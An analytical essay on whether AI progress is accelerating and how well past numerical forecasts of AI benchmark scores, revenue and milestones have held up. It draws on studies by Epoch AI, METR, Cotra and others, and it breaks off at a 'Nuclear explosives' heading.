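Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used hindcasting to look for acceleration. The study fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI ability. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated the test each time it added a result to the data.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of WeirdML results. The first three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times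 as fast.

However, several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, and any date is very uncertain. A pair of straight lines means that the rate changed once and is now steady, which gives two years for the 28-point gap, while an accelerating curve gives a shorter time. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

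A single straight line predicted progress on WeirdML best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. It also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a real change in the rate of progress.

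The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results, because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Lewis suspects that reasoning tests exaggerate the 2024 speed-up on both the ECI and METR's scale, and the same concern applies to this study.

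In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The slower trend was at about 133 in September 2024 and would have reached 174 in 2031, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached that score in November 2026.

Fable 5.2 is also about 6 points above the faster line, at the top of the 90% range. If the 14-point trend still held, a given record would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being that high. Several models could have set a record between June, when the trend data end, and November, so one score at the edge of the range is weak evidence of another change.

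### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence that progress has sped up again, at least at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this speed-up is in addition to much of the one Epoch AI found.

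The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the scores. If the rate in the 28-point example rose by these factors, the gap would close in 8 to 22 months, with a central estimate of 13. This is only an illustration, because the factors are for one company's models and the 14-point rate already includes some of the faster period.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

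The public ECI record shows a similar result. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 24 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, or about 15 points a year. It rose by another 24 points between GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5.2, or about 22 a year, which is 1.5 times as fast. If the second period ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 instead, progress is only 1.2 times as fast. The public evidence for a speed-up therefore depends heavily on the last few months. Epoch AI may also have revised the older scores slightly since September.

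The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, could explain the public models' scores. A single jump doesn't fit the scores of newer internal models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A lasting rise in the rate affects the date of reaching a distant threshold much more than a single jump does.

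METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Progress may be different on less well-specified work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict.

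Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

The exact factor matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress is, or is likely to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's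 Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July.

On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. With a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 does not mean much.

### Why calendar time is a stand-in for effort

AI models improve because developers buy more chips, hire more researchers and find better methods, so a trend plotted against time stays steady only if the combined effect of these efforts stays steady. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons. A forecast based on compute would therefore have been much the same as one based on time, just as Wright's law and Moore's law give similar forecasts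 of costs.

If the growth in effort changes, the two forecasts give different dates. Suppose training compute doubles twice a year and the best score rises by 14 points a year. If compute accounts for all of the improvement, each doubling adds 7 points, and a 28-point gap needs four doublings. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, closing the gap takes four years instead of two. If better methods account for half of the 14 points and keep improving at the same pace, the slowdown only reduces the gain to 10.5 points a year, and closing the gap takes 2.7 years.

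In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) separates these contributions by treating a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers". A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that reduces the compute needed for a given result. A new training method that gets the same result from half the chips has a multiplier of two. Finding such methods takes researchers' labor and compute to run experiments that test their ideas.

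AI can now do some of that labor. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

### How much faster the research must be

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra reaches this conclusion in three steps.

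How much faster methods must improve to double the overall rate of AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from methods. If methods and training compute each contribute half, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because it is uncertain how much progress has sped up and how much of the speedup is due to AI.

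Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays fixed, finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labor.

Finally, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which now happens faster. Steady growth in staff and compute used to make up for this, but a faster pace needs faster growth in labor too. Cotra estimates that after several months at the higher rate, the required increase in labor is perhaps tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. Tenfold here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about 12.

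This agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people often judge their own productivity poorly and small changes in Cotra's assumptions have large effects. Kwa (2026) used more concrete data from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Because coding is only part of research, Kwa applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

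### Whether the speed-up will compound

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assumption that it compounds has the least evidence of any part of the argument. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment and saw only the public version.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the compute multiplier lets AI do four times as much research labor, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. With experiment compute held fixed, Cotra's square-root rule means that four times the labor only doubles the pace. Progress still compounds because the pace grows more than the research required, so each doubling takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the last one. If the first takes six months, the next few take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months, and even infinitely many doublings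 would take only two years. Like the hyperbolic curve for time horizons, this model has to fail before then, but progress could speed up enormously before it does.

Now suppose each doubling of the multiplier only doubles the labor. The pace rises by a factor of √2, or 1.41, which is less than the 1.5 needed to keep up with the growing difficulty. Each doubling then takes about 6% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does more and more of the research.

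These numbers are invented, and the public evidence can't show which case is closer to reality. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be especially useful here. A year of faster progress would fit either case, because AI can raise the rate once without continuing to raise it.

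### Limits on compute and longer timelines

Growth in compute may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers can't keep expanding compute at the present rate for more than a few years, because doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If they haven't built AGI by then, progress would depend more on gradual gains in efficiency and could be much slower.

The same essay gives a reason to expect an earlier slowdown. It attributes much of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 to the growth of reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, developers could increase it very quickly without spending much more overall, but they can't once it makes up a large part of the budget. The essay's best guess was that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

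Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect on dates. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace. If progress then returns to the old rate, horizons remain about ten times as long as they would have been, and models reach every later threshold about two years earlier. A forecaster who correctly predicts the return to the old rate but extrapolates from the old trend line can still give dates that are two years too late.

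The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Fable 5.2 was above the ECI trend, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. But the slowdown could still begin in 2027, which is within the essay's predicted range, and AI's help with research may be hiding a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical of compounding. Erdil discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, in a November conversation published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil saw a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of compute and roughly fixed data, and thought the evidence too weak for a higher figure. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly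 more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

This disagreement is largely about the condition in Cotra's argument. If experiments need more compute than developers have, faster researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. The square-root rule accounts for some of this waiting, but a stricter limit would stop the feedback much sooner. Kokotajlo expects the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, such as their need for large amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI automates the research.

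Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel also reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. These figures are compatible because they allow for two futures, one in which AI progress speeds up further progress and one in which it doesn't. Neither the median date alone nor a single rate with a margin of error would describe either future well.

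## How dated forecasts of AI benchmark scores have turned out

People have published numerical forecasts of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, mostly one to three years ahead, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022, came fairly close for 2025, and seem to have been too cautious about 2026.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

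Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey that asked them to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's analysis, most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but few had more than five years of it. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so as a group they expected unusually fast progress.

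| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Steady progress reaches the forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 11 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 15 months, or 21 after o3 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 7 months |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 9 months |
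| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 12 months |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code that a system starts with, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts, so the scores are not percentages. Two benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open.

The last column converts each error into time by assuming that the score rose in a straight line all year. On Cybench, forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47, so the score would have reached their forecast after 27/47 of the year, or about seven months, which makes the forecast five months too late. On SWE-bench Verified, they were only 7 points too high, but progress after o3 was so slow that reaching 88% at that pace would have taken nine extra months, or more than a year if progress is measured in log-odds. A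 small score error near the top of a scale can therefore mean a larger date error than a big score error in the middle.

Among the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and thought the benchmark was hard. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Those who overestimated SWE-bench Verified gave reasons that Epoch AI still finds sensible, such as how hard developers were working to raise their scores on it. But all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so to reach 88%, a single system would have needed to solve more problems than all of them combined.

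The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive because it resulted from errors that partly cancelled out. The median was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterward. The 24% starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 had scored about 19%.

OSWorld has a different problem. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI also corrected the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. Costa recommends that forecasters set their scoring plan in advance and include an accuracy check after the benchmark changes. The survey had no such check for OSWorld.

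Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained it varied from 70% to 87%, close to the ideal 80%. However, everyone was predicting the same five numbers, so this is a test on only five outcomes.

### Revenue and other effects

The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the actual figure.

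Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to about $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8 times.

Measured in time, though, the revenue error is about the same size as the Cybench error. If revenue grew by a constant percentage each month from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, it passed the forecast $16 billion after about seven months, or five months early. With growth that fast, a five-month error can leave a forecast short by half the total.

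The errors on other real-world questions went in both directions. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

### MATH and MMLU in 2021

Earlier forecasts of benchmark scores were much less accurate. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

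*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the contestants predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. The contestants had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025. Steinhardt had found that prediction surprisingly bold, but scores passed 50% three years earlier than predicted.

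The 50.3% came from a single system, Minerva, whose results Google published on the day Steinhardt had set for scoring the forecasts. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a contestant could express, but that does not explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and that forecast had no such limit. The 50.3% score, reached four years before 2026, was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for MATH scores in 2026.

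Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on the third benchmark, which tested video recognition. It was slower than expected on the fourth, which measured how well image classifiers resist changes to pictures meant to mislead them.

Forecasts made after Minerva were better. Steinhardt registered predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU.

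Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts. Most of the expected improvements had happened, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. A forecast can therefore be close to the actual score even if the forecaster overlooks one of the causes of improvement.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for forecasts over somewhat longer periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate.

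The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to what actually happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
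| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, and its problems require full proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 2.3% chance.

One such surprise would not prove much, but both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions. The four misses are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. Still, superforecasters should have considered that improvement more likely.

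The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

### Backtests of statistical methods

Researchers can also test forecasting methods on past scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

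The researchers sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for models on the frontier. This tests how well a method predicts the scores of the next group of models, not scores a fixed number of months ahead.

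The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve that relates scores directly to training compute or release date. The others first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Another, PC-1, summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks in one number, much like the ECI.

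| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |

The entries are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Pimpale and colleagues link the direct use of training compute to Owen (2024) and adjust the compute figures as Owen proposed. The best method used release dates and PC-1 instead. Its error of 8.2 points equals six to seven months of progress on a benchmark rising 15 points a year.

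That is encouraging, but picking the best of six methods after seeing the results makes the error look smaller than a forecaster should expect. Each group also had few frontier models, so the differences between methods are noisy.

The paper's own forecasts for January 2026, which used release dates and Elo, were a stricter test. The paper came out in February 2025, so its forecasts can be compared with the AI Digest survey.

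| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical method was slightly better on the first two benchmarks and much worse on the third. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had no public results from carefully optimized agents, so their forecast assumed a simple set-up. Their method also left out the extra computing that reasoning models use while working, which they warned might make it too conservative. Many of the survey's respondents had just seen what o3 could do.

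Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters can be more confident when several independent trends point the same way. The two approaches gave similar forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but both were too high on one and far too low on the other. They were not independent enough for their agreement to justify much more confidence, because the survey's respondents and the statistical method relied on much of the same history.

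### Forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Cotra also predicted an ECI score of 169, up from 154, and revenue of $110 billion for the same three AI companies.

The time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half the time horizon predicted for the end of the year. Cotra put little weight on the exact estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But she noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and raised her year-end forecast to over 100 hours. By autumn, one report put the time horizon of OpenAI's best model at about a working week, roughly the 80th percentile of the January forecast.

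Cotra's ECI forecast took longer to be proved wrong. It had the score rising from 154 in January to 169 at the end of December, which at a steady pace meant about 163 in August. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a set of forecasts from the group behind AI 2027, gave the score that month as 161, so the forecast seemed slightly too high. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was already 5 points above the forecast for the end of December. Cotra had expected 5 points of progress to take about four months.

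Experts and superforecasters made a similar forecast in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from April 20 to May 11, in which respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

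On May 8, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With almost eight months left in the year, that was already above the public's year-end forecast and within half an hour of the other two. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the forecasters had in effect assumed the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, even though recent growth had been faster.

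Their longer-range forecasts implied much slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months would reach 8 hours in about 17 months, in the autumn of 2027. Some caution makes sense because the trend might slow, but it would have to slow a lot to match the experts' date.

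Cotra had also chosen ten practical tasks, giving AI systems about an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI systems had clearly done two of the likelier tasks. They had finished a Pokémon game, and several had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. They could probably also make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and they were close to making a coherent four-minute video.

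AI systems seemed to have achieved only one of the five less likely tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and even that was debatable because they might not explain their proofs well enough. Organizing a wedding was still far off. Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but added that easily specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline favors finding that they were too low. If a forecast is for a score of 169 by December, a higher score in November shows that it was too low, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Cotra also returned to the ten tasks because of a wave of AI results in mathematics, the area where progress was furthest ahead of the forecasts. For both reasons, the full results for 2026 may look less one-sided than the early ones.

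### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and includes dated predictions for scores, spending and revenue. Its creators graded the 2025 predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

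The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among the clearest misses. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The best score at the end of the year, 80.9%, was still below the mid-year forecast. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category instead. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was especially low, partly because the group had overestimated that effect at the start. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

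By August 2026, the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Some of that increase may reflect faster progress, but the new grading also left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. An event that the scenario places two years ahead would take 3.1 years at 65% of the predicted pace and 2.2 years at 90%.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, each with a deadline of about a year. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

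Most of these predictions concern companies, governments and products rather than benchmark scores. The report's predictions up to 2024 were most accurate on the AI industry, at 75%, and least accurate on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each. The report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

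The authors grade their own predictions, though they publish a reason for each verdict. It is also hard to judge their skill from a hit rate of 48%, because they did not attach probabilities to the predictions. That rate would be excellent for events with a one-in-ten chance and poor for events that were almost certain.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the benchmark forecasts above were too low. Results exceeded the forecasts on three of four benchmarks in the first year of Steinhardt's contest and on all four AI questions in the persuasion tournament. They also exceeded the forecasts on four of five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, though only slightly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

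Correcting every new forecast upward by the same amount would be a mistake. The large errors of 2021 and 2022 were made before Minerva or just after its release, and later forecasters have adjusted. The direction of the error also depends on the forecaster. AI 2027 predicted fast progress and overestimated it in 2025. Cotra placed third in the AI Digest survey despite overestimating every benchmark except FrontierMath.

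AI systems also seem to lean toward late dates. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict the dates of scientific advances that came after their training data ended (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*). On average, all six predicted dates that were too late, by about 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

The design of the test explains some of this. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the model could be at most about seven months too early on any question but many years too late. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to look late on a list of only advances that have already happened. GPT-5.4's average error of 9.5 months is therefore weak evidence of a real bias.

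### Trend lines and judgment

The persuasion tournament offers the most direct comparison between people and simple formulas. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

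Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI scores can change quickly. Assuming no change on MATH, for example, would have produced a 2025 forecast at or below the 2022 level, which would have been far too low.

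In 2021, forecasters had barely any MATH results to extrapolate from. The benchmark was a few months old, only a couple of models had published results, and all the scores were close to zero. No reasonable extrapolation from those scores would have reached 50% a year later. For Cybench in 2025, forecasters did have a trend they could extrapolate, but some of those who underestimated progress had ignored it.

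Judgment helps when forecasters know something missing from the data, as with reasoning models and RE-Bench, but it can also mislead them. Epoch AI's survey analyst had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% in 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at or below graduate level. But the problems' academic level did not match how hard they were for AI systems, and the result was 40.7%.

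A sensible method is to start from the trend, adjust for specific new information, and take the median of several people's forecasts. The 2025 results suggest that this method will often come within half a year of the right date for scores in the middle of a benchmark's range.

### From one year to ten

An accurate one-year forecast is much weaker evidence about a forecaster's predictions for the next decade than about their predictions for the next year. The AI Futures Project notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date.

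That inference is weak because survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect a long wait for human-level AI, because they doubt that the scores measure what matters. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore cannot settle the disagreement about when it will arrive.

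Similarly, participants' accuracy on the persuasion tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that both experts and superforecasters stayed close to their original views after four months of discussion.

Even for a benchmark score, one year is too short to test the growth rate behind a long forecast. Suppose one forecaster expects the ECI frontier to rise 12 points a year and another expects 16, and that random yearly departures from the trend have a standard deviation of 5 points. After one year their forecasts differ by 4 points, less than a typical departure, so either could easily come closer by luck. After ten years they differ by 40 points. With about six years of results, the average yearly gain would have a standard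 error of 2 points, small enough to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

The error formula for cost forecasts is also a reason for caution about long-range forecasts. When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year, even if the underlying rate never changes. Nobody can yet score a ten-year forecast on today's benchmarks, because none of them is that old.

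The tournament's next large set of longer-range questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

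## Breakthroughs that came earlier than expected

People usually describe a breakthrough as early because it came before experts predicted it would. This counts against trend extrapolation only if the breakthrough also came before the date the measured trend implied. For example, some respondents to the AI Digest survey ignored the existing trend on Cybench, which partly explains their surprise. Nobody had measured progress on some famous problems, so breakthroughs on those can't be compared with a trend.

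### A search for jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, including the size of ships, the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

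size of jump = (new value − previous value) / past rate − years since the previous value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years ahead of the trend. If past growth was exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 100 years as large, and calls it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value broke it.

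The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump.

That share is much higher than it would be for trends picked at random, because AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The 32% is therefore at best a loose upper limit. Even in this sample, a trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. But this average includes long stretches of early history with poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

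The study is less informative about the smaller jumps that matter for AI dates. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would put a model 140 points above the trend. A 14-point jump would be far too small to count in the study, yet it would bring every later date forward by a year. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the record of chess programs as so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend is eye-catching, but most AI benchmark forecasts cover less than four years.

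Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new compound raised it sharply, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any before it, had no such effect. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

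### Nuclear explosives

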